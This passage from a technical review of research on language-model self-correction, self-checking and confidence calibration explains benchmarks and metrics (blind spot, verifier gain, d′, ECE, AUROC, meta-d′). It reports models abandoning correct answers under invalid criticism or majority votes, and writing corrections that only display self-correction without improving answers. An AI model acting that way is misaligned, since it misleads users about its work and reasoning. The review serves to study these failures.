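Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent gains. Reviewing takes extra responses, which a model could use for fresh attempts instead. On GSM8K, a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the same model reached 83.0% with the same number of responses. Some review prompts also contained instructions missing from the original prompt. On a constrained writing task, adding those instructions to the original prompt gave a score of 81.8, which the review then lowered to 75.1.

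Most of these tests used samples of 200 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Scores also depended on the wording of the review prompt. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K with one prompt and 58.0% with another. The experiments are good evidence about the models and prompts of 2023, but they came before developers trained models to reason at length, so they do not establish a limit for later models.

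### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate these explanations by planting the same error either in the model's own response, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies. If a model corrects 23 × 3 = 66 in a user's message but continues without correcting the same line in its own response, it evidently had the arithmetic it needed.

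Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is the model's own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 65%. Tsui found a similar average, 64.5%, for 14 open models without reasoning training. The tests used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and 448 solutions containing real errors made by language models. Tsui could also run the test on some closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

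Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several datasets of ordinary example responses, the median response contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. Training one model on 5,306 examples of error correction cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models evidently could correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

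However, every item in the three datasets contains an error, so the score cannot measure any harm from adding "Wait". A model that changed whatever came before "Wait" would score well on these datasets but would spoil correct answers in ordinary use.

The blind spot also seems to explain only a small share of the errors that models make and fail to correct in practice. When Tsui moved such errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may well have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Moving an error into the user's message changes who appears to have made it, but it also makes the model start a new response instead of continuing an old one. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to conversational role and makes no claim about whether models recognise their own writing.

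### Flawed first steps

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which routinely write "wait" and "let me check", recover from errors more easily. It used LaBoR, a set of 53 competition mathematics problems, each paired with a flawed opening to the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the openings. Liao and colleagues kept an opening only if it led that model to a wrong answer and neither that model nor a related 14-billion-parameter model recovered when allowed to reason further.

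Each flawed opening was placed inside the reasoning of eight open models. Most of the models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from the question alone, but Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored highest at 47.2%, did not lose any points. Each problem is worth 1.9 points, so the smallest of these drops is about two problems. Two models that other developers had trained further from the same DeepSeek model solved more of the problems from scratch than it did, but they lost more points with the flawed openings (9.4 and 9.5, against 3.7).

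A second experiment by Liao and colleagues produced much larger drops. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model continued from this text to the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was unaltered. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. The comparison exaggerates the failure to self-correct, because the unaltered text still contained the right answer for the model to copy. Even so, the altered text kept most of a sound derivation, and the smaller model usually failed to recover the right number from it.

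Liao and colleagues could not run the main test properly on closed models because their developers don't let outsiders write into the model's reasoning. They put the flawed opening in the user's message instead, and the results did not follow the main pattern. Tsui's finding that models treat an error differently when it comes from the user gives a reason to expect this. Tests with the mathematics benchmark OMEGA showed that models can also abandon correct answers on their own, without a planted error.

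### When checking pays off

Self-checking can also serve as a filter. A model generates answers until a verifier, which may be the same model, accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit as:

Verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, for a gain of 22 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, no matter how many of its verdicts are correct.

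The study covered 37 models and nine tests. Verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. Verifiers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembled their own solutions. This bias undermines self-checking in particular, because a model is most likely to accept its own answers.

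The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models had already done most of the useful checking while solving the problems. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but these counts don't prove it, because a written check may not affect the answer.

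Self-checking helped most in mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku, where verifying an answer can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with factual questions, which take the same knowledge to check as to answer, so it is less effective against factual hallucinations than against arithmetic errors. For example, a model can test 23 × 3 = 66 by adding 23 three times and getting 69. But if it has learned that a gross is 120, rereading its answer won't reveal that the correct number is 144.

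### Training a model to check itself

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, rewarding one version for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The second version's training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it could not score well by always giving the same verdict. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests ("solving") and accuracy at judging solutions by a DeepSeek model ("checking").

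| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check | Checking: before training | Checking: trained to solve | Checking: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The models trained only to check work did about as well at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The largest of them averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, while its solving-trained counterpart averaged 4,458. In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems. Training a model to check work made it considerably better at recovering from these mistakes, while training it to solve problems barely helped.

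Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking, whereas learning to check improves solving. The results for the two smaller models fit the first claim. Those for the largest don't, at least when it judges another model's solutions, where solving training raised its checking accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from checking training. The second claim also needs some care, because solving training did little for the smallest model. On the MATH500 test, it raised that model's majority-vote accuracy only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so checking training had only a small gain to match. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show what the same training would do for a larger model or for factual errors.

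### When reflection entrenches an error

Checking can also make an answer worse by giving the model bad reasons to keep it. In the NeurIPS paper *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited reasoning traces on 1,515 questions about internet protocols. They chose this field because published specifications show which claims are true.

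On questions without planted errors, traces that ended in a hallucination contained an average of 9.3 explicit reflections, in which the model returned to an earlier claim, compared with 4.4 in traces that ended correctly. Expressions such as "but wait" appeared an average of 27.9 times in the hallucinated traces and 12.7 times in the correct ones. Length explains only part of the difference, because the hallucinated traces were longer but also had more reflections per 1,000 tokens (6.6 compared with 4.3), so frequent self-doubt in a trace does not indicate that its answer is right.

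These counts do not establish that reflection caused the errors, since unfamiliar questions could cause both more doubt and more mistakes. The individual traces are better evidence, because in some of them the model's output raised doubts about a false claim, added an unsupported assumption in the claim's favour, and then treated the claim as more certain than before.

The study also included questions with planted false statements. In the cases that ended in hallucination, the models corrected or rejected 74% of the planted errors while reasoning. They still reached conclusions that depended on those errors, often after making up new false claims that fitted the question's premise.

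Lu, Liu and colleagues tried to repair hallucinated traces by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. The models accepted 71.83% of the edits but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. In some traces the model accepted the correction but then repeated other errors, and in others it rejected the correction and introduced new ones. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. The sample probably makes repair look harder than it usually is, because it included only questions on which the models had hallucinated consistently over several attempts. Still, correcting one false step is often not enough, because the model may reach the same wrong answer another way.

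### Voicing doubt and recovering from error

FINAL Bench, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks in 15 fields, scores models separately on voicing doubt and acting on it. "Metacognitive accuracy" covers stated confidence and awareness of limits, while "error recovery" covers finding and correcting errors. Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.694 on the first and 0.302 on the second, and both averages match the individual model scores. The FINAL Bench paper concludes that models can say they might be wrong but cannot act on that doubt.

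Much of this gap has simpler explanations in the tasks and the rubric. Many of the prompts include an instruction to state confidence, but only some include one to backtrack after finding an error, which may account for part of the gap. A model also can't show recovery if it makes no error. In one task, a hotel manager claims that uncountably many new guests can fit into a full hotel with countably many rooms. The marking notes describe a response that first accepts the claim and then corrects itself. A model that rejected the claim at once would show less recovery, even though its reasoning would be better.

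The designers also ran the tasks in a second condition, with added prompting for self-correction. The average recovery mark rose from 0.302 to 0.835, and the overall score, out of 100, rose by 14.05 points. Recovery, which has a weight of 25%, accounts for about 13.3 of those points. The mark for a correct final answer and two other marks together contributed only 0.2% of the gain. The prompting led models to write many more corrections without making their answers noticeably more correct. This looks more like compliance with a request to display self-correction than better reasoning.

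The set is also small for the number of categories it covers, with only 14 tasks on self-correction and seven on resolving contradictions. A language model marks the answers in steps of 0.25, so a few generous or harsh marks can shift the score for a whole category.

### Revision under criticism as signal detection

Users often challenge a model's answers, and the model should revise an answer when the criticism is valid but not otherwise. Tests that use only mistaken criticism cannot measure this, because a model that never changed its answers would get full marks. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, a 2026 technical report by jbarnes850, uses both valid and invalid criticism. It scores the results with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures the ability to tell signal from noise separately from the general tendency to report a signal.

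| Situation | Model revises | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, valid criticism | Hit | Miss |
| Right answer, invalid criticism | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the normal quantile, the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that revises equally often in both situations has a d′ of 0, regardless of how often it revises. The criterion c is the negative of the average of the two z-values and measures the general tendency to hold firm. It is negative for a model that leans towards revising.

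Qwen3.5 9B accepted valid criticism 92.4% of the time and invalid criticism 36.1% of the time. Its d′ is therefore z(0.924) − z(0.361) = 1.43 − (−0.36) ≈ 1.79. The table gives results for four of the six models in the main test, which used 969 science and common-sense questions.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.993 | 0.820 | 1.55 | −1.69 |
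| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.986 | 0.873 | 1.06 | −1.67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.924 | 0.361 | 1.79 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.637 | 0.099 | 1.64 | +0.47 |

The first and last models have similar d′ values but behave very differently. Under invalid criticism, Qwen3.5 0.8B abandoned about 376 of its 458 right answers, while Gemma abandoned about 75 of 758. Qwen's d′ is also sensitive to a few misses because its hit rate is close to 1, where z changes steeply. It missed about four of 511 valid criticisms, and three or four more misses would have lowered its d′ by about 0.26. Reports should therefore give d′ with the two rates used to calculate it, just as they should give a net change in accuracy with the transition table.

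Another problem with the design is that valid criticism always goes to wrong answers and invalid criticism to right ones. If a model is less confident when it is wrong, it could get a positive d′ by giving in whenever it was unsure, without weighing the criticism at all. Confidence does seem to contribute to the scores, since Qwen3.5 9B gave in to invalid criticism on 51.1% of the right answers it was less confident about and on 21.7% of the others. But most of the discrimination depended on the content of the criticism. When jbarnes850 replaced the detailed criticisms with a template that varied only in the answer it recommended, d′ fell from 1.2 to 0.3 on the same questions and model.

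The ability to tell good criticism from bad also weakened when a later experiment kept the criticism the same but added the votes of a panel of reviewers to the prompt. When the panel voted 5–2 for the wrong course of action, Qwen3.5 9B's d′ fell from 1.53 to −0.10, which means it no longer distinguished good criticism from bad. With a 4–3 vote, its d′ was 0.63. Gemma 4 26B-A4B's d′ fell from 1.48 to 0.60 with the 5–2 vote, so it kept some ability to discriminate. These tests used 240 trials per condition. The Qwen3.5 models in the main test answered with extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for the same models when they reason at length.

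### Arguments and majorities in MEDLEY-BENCH

MEDLEY-BENCH, the test in which 35 models revised their answers twice, tests models under similar pressure. Abtahi and colleagues had each model assess five claims per problem and state its confidence in each. The model then reviewed its own answers, and afterwards saw the other systems' views with a summary of the majority position. The change after the first step measures self-revision, and the further change after the second measures social influence. The problems cover medical diagnosis, system faults, code review, software architecture and statistics. For the 100 problems without a known answer, the scoring relies largely on the majority view of 28 other models and on marks from language-model judges. Three judge models also checked the majority view and found it wrong on 43 claims, where a model earned credit for resisting it.

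In a follow-up with 11 models, the researchers inverted the reported strength of the consensus and left the arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano moved by 1.5 points or less, while those of Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 3.1 moved by 7.3 and 11.6 points. The first three seem to have relied mainly on the arguments and the other two on the reported consensus. Models that appealed to the majority more often in the ordinary test tended to have scores that moved further. The rank correlation was −0.82, negative because higher marks meant more attention to arguments. This result is promising but tentative, since it comes from only 11 hand-picked models.

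In the main test, the 34 models that completed every problem scored between 49.4 and 62.2 overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first, ahead of several larger models. Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation was every model's weakest ability relative to its own average. This is hard to reconcile with their leaderboard, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.3 for evaluation and 74.5 for self-regulation, because subtracting a model's average from all its ability scores should not change their order. Even where evaluation does come last, it may have been marked more strictly than the other abilities, since the study has no human scores to show how hard each scale is.

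## Scoring whether confidence tracks correctness

A model that fails to repair a wrong answer can still warn the user by reporting low confidence in it. Such warnings are useful only if confidence tracks correctness, which can mean two things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one has perfect sensitivity but is badly calibrated.

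### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates this number like any other text, so it depends on how people usually write about confidence as well as on the model's uncertainty. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that in the experiments in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), three round numbers made up more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated confidence is also usually too high. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 100% confidence on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95% on the other, whether or not it was right. On another task in the same study, however, its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy.

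Token probabilities avoid the need to ask. For an answer of L tokens, testers often average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to them:

Confidence = (1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)]

This score also measures how predictable the wording is. If a model splits its probability between "15" and "fifteen pens", each wording looks less certain than the model is of the answer, while a memorised falsehood can look very certain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because it rewarded confident responses. In reasoning models, the trace largely settles the answer before the model writes it, so the final tokens can look almost certain even if the reasoning was shaky.

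Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, checks whether repeated responses support the original one. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the responses by meaning, so that "15" and "fifteen pens" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, with p(m) as the share of responses that have meaning m, it is:

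Semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) × log p(m)

If seven of ten responses to the pen problem mean 15, two mean 18 and one means 12, the entropy is about 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0. Both methods measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that a gross is 120 may repeat the error in all ten responses.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaQA, a method designed to catch such errors. The model rewrites its answer as several paraphrases and negations, then judges each separately as true, false or uncertain. If it answered that a gross is 120 items, it might judge "120 items make a gross" and "a gross is not 120 items". Rejecting a paraphrase or accepting a negation raises the hallucination score. With Mistral-7B, MetaQA reached an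 average F1 of 0.435 at detecting hallucinations, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, and it also outperformed SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. An F1 of 0.435 still means many missed hallucinations or false alarms. A model's difficulty with negation or tendency to agree can also affect the score, and a false answer that the model consistently affirms will pass every check.

Testers can also infer confidence from what a model chooses to do. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, described below, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) has models keep or withdraw answers they have already given. These choices depend on both a model's confidence and how much risk it accepts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its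 confidence fell below 38.6%.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin b contains n_b answers, then:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

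Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

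Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its six right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and its four wrong answers have 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and as 0.5 if the two are tied. The four right answers at 0.8 or above contribute 16 in total, the one at 0.7 contributes 3.5, and the one at 0.6 contributes 3. The AUROC is therefore 22.5 / 24 ≈ 0.94. A second model gives the same ten answers but reports a confidence of 0.6 every time.

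| Score | Varied confidence | 0.6 every time |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, with a bin for each confidence value | 0.26 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.5 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its 60% accuracy, but that confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all ten answers in one bin, the first model's ECE falls from 0.26 to 0.06, because overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel out, leaving an average confidence of 0.66 against an accuracy of 0.60.

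The Brier score ranks these two models sensibly, but it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.95 as its confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, well below 0.134, even though its confidence never varies. To see how much a model's confidence contributes, we can compare its Brier score with a × (1 − a), the score it would get by always giving its own accuracy, a, as its confidence.

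### Results for recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy, ECE and Brier scores for recent models. The last column below adds this comparison with constant confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
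| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly identical Brier scores for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while Claude's confidence improved its score by about twice as much over the constant-confidence baseline (0.079 against 0.040). Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating 69.4% confidence every time. Its confidence may still separate right from wrong answers to some extent, since poor calibration can cancel out the benefit to its score.

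Sensitivity becomes harder to measure as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to detect. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. Each score is based on 108 questions. GPT-5 got only six wrong and GPT-4.1 mini only four, so one unusual error could change the ranking. GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling of the test, so it has no usable AUROC.

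The same problem affects Cacioli's test of whether models keep or withdraw their answers, which covered 20 models and 524 questions. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. Averaged over five tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.4 points, GPT-5.4 scored 27.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1.0, keeping about 97% of its answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although all its answers on four of the tasks were right.

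Cacioli reports that the ranking by this score is roughly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. But on one task Claude Sonnet gave only two wrong answers out of 88, and those two answers contribute almost half of its overall average. Its score on that task was 93.0, which corresponds to withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. A single run of this test is therefore weak evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and self-monitoring.

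### Separating task skill from self-monitoring

Another problem with AUROC is that it depends on how good the model is at the task. If the evidence is clear to a model in most cases, it can easily recognise the few unclear ones, so two models that monitor themselves equally well can have different AUROCs. Signal detection theory, which the previous section used to score revisions under criticism, can adjust for this.

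In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model decides whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. The theory treats the model's evidence as a single number x, which is higher when a deletion seems more likely. x follows one normal distribution for intact sentences and another for altered ones. If their means are −1 and +1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, then the task skill d′, which is the distance between the means, is 2. A model that answers "deleted" whenever x is above 0 will then be right about 84% of the time on both kinds of sentence. The formula from the previous section recovers d′ from the answers alone: z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 2.

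Confidence depends on how far x is from the point where the answer changes. Suppose the model reports high confidence when x is above 1 or below −1. The two distributions then imply high confidence for about 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Moving the cutoffs to 0.5 and −0.5 would make the model report high confidence more often, raising these shares to 82% and 42%, but d′ would still be 2, and the model would still use all the evidence in setting its confidence.

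Now suppose a real model has the same accuracy but reports high confidence on 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. No choice of symmetric cutoffs gives both of these shares when d′ is 2. They match what an ideal observer with a d′ of only 1 would report using cutoffs of 1 and −1. The value 1 is the model's meta-d′, defined as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

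M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1 / 2 = 0.5

A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means some of that evidence is lost. A ratio above 1 is possible if the model gains more information after answering. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts d′ from meta-d′, which would give −1 here. With more than two confidence levels, software searches for the meta-d′ and cutoffs that make the observed ratings most probable.

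The method assumes that the task is a choice between two kinds of item, and that the evidence from each kind is normally distributed on a single scale, usually with equal spread. It also assumes that the confidence rating draws on the same evidence as the answer. Real data can violate any of these assumptions. Servajean and Servajean note that recent psychology research has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is independent of task skill and of the general tendency to be confident.

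### M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral

Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three tasks: judging sentiment (20,000 sentences), telling speech from writing (10,000), and detecting a deleted "the" (10,000). The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
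| Sentiment | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Deleted "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Deleted "the" | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

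All three models had useful confidence, though none reached an M-ratio of 1. GPT-5's M-ratio was almost the same on sentiment as on speech and writing, although its AUROC was much higher on sentiment (0.87 versus 0.73). DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. Across the nine rows, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so differences in AUROC between tasks mostly reflect how easy the tasks are. When the models had similar d′ on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed.

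Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would act on their uncertainty. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, GPT-5 gave that answer less readily on every task. On speech and writing, its criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 or 1.00, depending on which answer was described as risky. The other two models' criteria usually moved in the right direction, but by less.

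### Where the ratio fails

Most questions people ask a chatbot do not offer two fixed answers. "How many pens are left?" has no pair of stimulus types to tell apart, so it has no d′ in the required sense. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied the M-ratio to open questions, but Cacioli later withdrew those results. If a tester treats "right" and "wrong" as the two stimulus types, both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones.

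The revised study uses an information measure that does not need a two-way choice:

Normalised information = information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

The score is 0 for a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and 1 for a model whose confidence fully distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Small samples inflate the score, so Cacioli subtracts the score that remains after randomly shuffling the confidence values. With confidence measured from token probabilities, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.151 (Gemma 2) and 0.300 (the base version of Llama 3) on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. All four scored lowest on science and technology.

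Marking errors can also distort a confidence score. Cacioli's automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the answer appeared inside a longer sentence. Before Cacioli corrected the marking, the four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on accuracy and confidence information. Afterwards, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on a second dataset, and Cacioli no longer claims a trade-off between the two. AUROC, a simpler measure, ranked the four models in the same order as the information measure, so it would have led to the same conclusions on this sample.

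### The DMC framework

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) avoids the problem of open questions by converting multiple-choice tests into two-way choices. Its framework, DMC, pairs the correct option with each wrong option and presents every pair in both orders. A tester collects the language model's answers and its confidence in them. DMC calculates actual task skill from the answers, then fits a signal detection model to infer the skill that would produce the observed confidence if the language model monitored itself optimally. The score is the inferred skill divided by the actual skill, which closely resembles the M-ratio.

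Wang and colleagues used eight datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, medicine and business ethics. The table gives average scores for three ways of obtaining confidence.

| Model | Plain stated confidence | Stated after listing candidate answers | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

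The method of obtaining confidence affected scores as much as the choice of model. GPT-3.5 scored much higher when its confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers than GPT-4 did when it simply stated its confidence. A ratio can therefore be interpreted only if the method is known.

Wang and colleagues conclude that DMC separates metacognition from task ability, on the grounds that its scores barely change between datasets. With plain stated confidence, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.009 for DMC and 0.73 for AUROC. This is weak evidence, since a measure that always returned 0.32 would be even more stable. The stability is also surprising, given that Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between tasks in Servajean and Servajean's experiments. The AUROC figure looks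 odd too, because if every AUROC were between 0.5 and 1, the coefficient of variation could not exceed about 0.35. A value of 0.73 requires some scores below chance. A better test of DMC would vary task skill in simulated models whose self-monitoring is known, and check that DMC still recovers their self-monitoring.

### Self-monitoring or visible difficulty

A model could score well on all these measures without monitoring itself. For example, it could learn that models usually get questions about obscure dates wrong, and state low confidence on them without using any information about its own knowledge. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ does not solve this, because it adjusts for overall skill but not for the difficulty of each question.

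In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this explanation on 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using six benchmarks. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer, yes or no. On five of the benchmarks, when a model answered correctly with extra context, they also asked whether it could have done so without that context. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. On SQuAD, which Moran and Whiting turned into a general-knowledge test, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence.

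They then looked at questions on which one model answered yes and another answered no. If confidence reflected a model's knowledge of its own abilities, the model that answered yes should do better on those questions. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037 on SQuAD, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy. Other models' confidence often predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o's share of yes answers over 20 attempts predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the average judgement of all the models.

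The correlation disappeared on every test except mathematics, where the reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. A user might not care about the distinction, since trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it. Moran and Whiting also tested only yes-or-no judgements about whether a model could answer a question. Their results do not rule out that graded confidence in an answer the model has just given contains more information about the model itself.

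### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts metacognition tests used on animals, which cannot report their confidence as a percentage. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's number of right answers. The model had already answered the same questions in an ordinary test, so Ackerman could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong or been unsure about.

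To control for visible difficulty, Ackerman measured how much of each decision could be explained by the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, answer type and human difficulty rating. For models with accessible token probabilities, he also asked what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated the partial correlation between earlier performance and delegation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of these controls.

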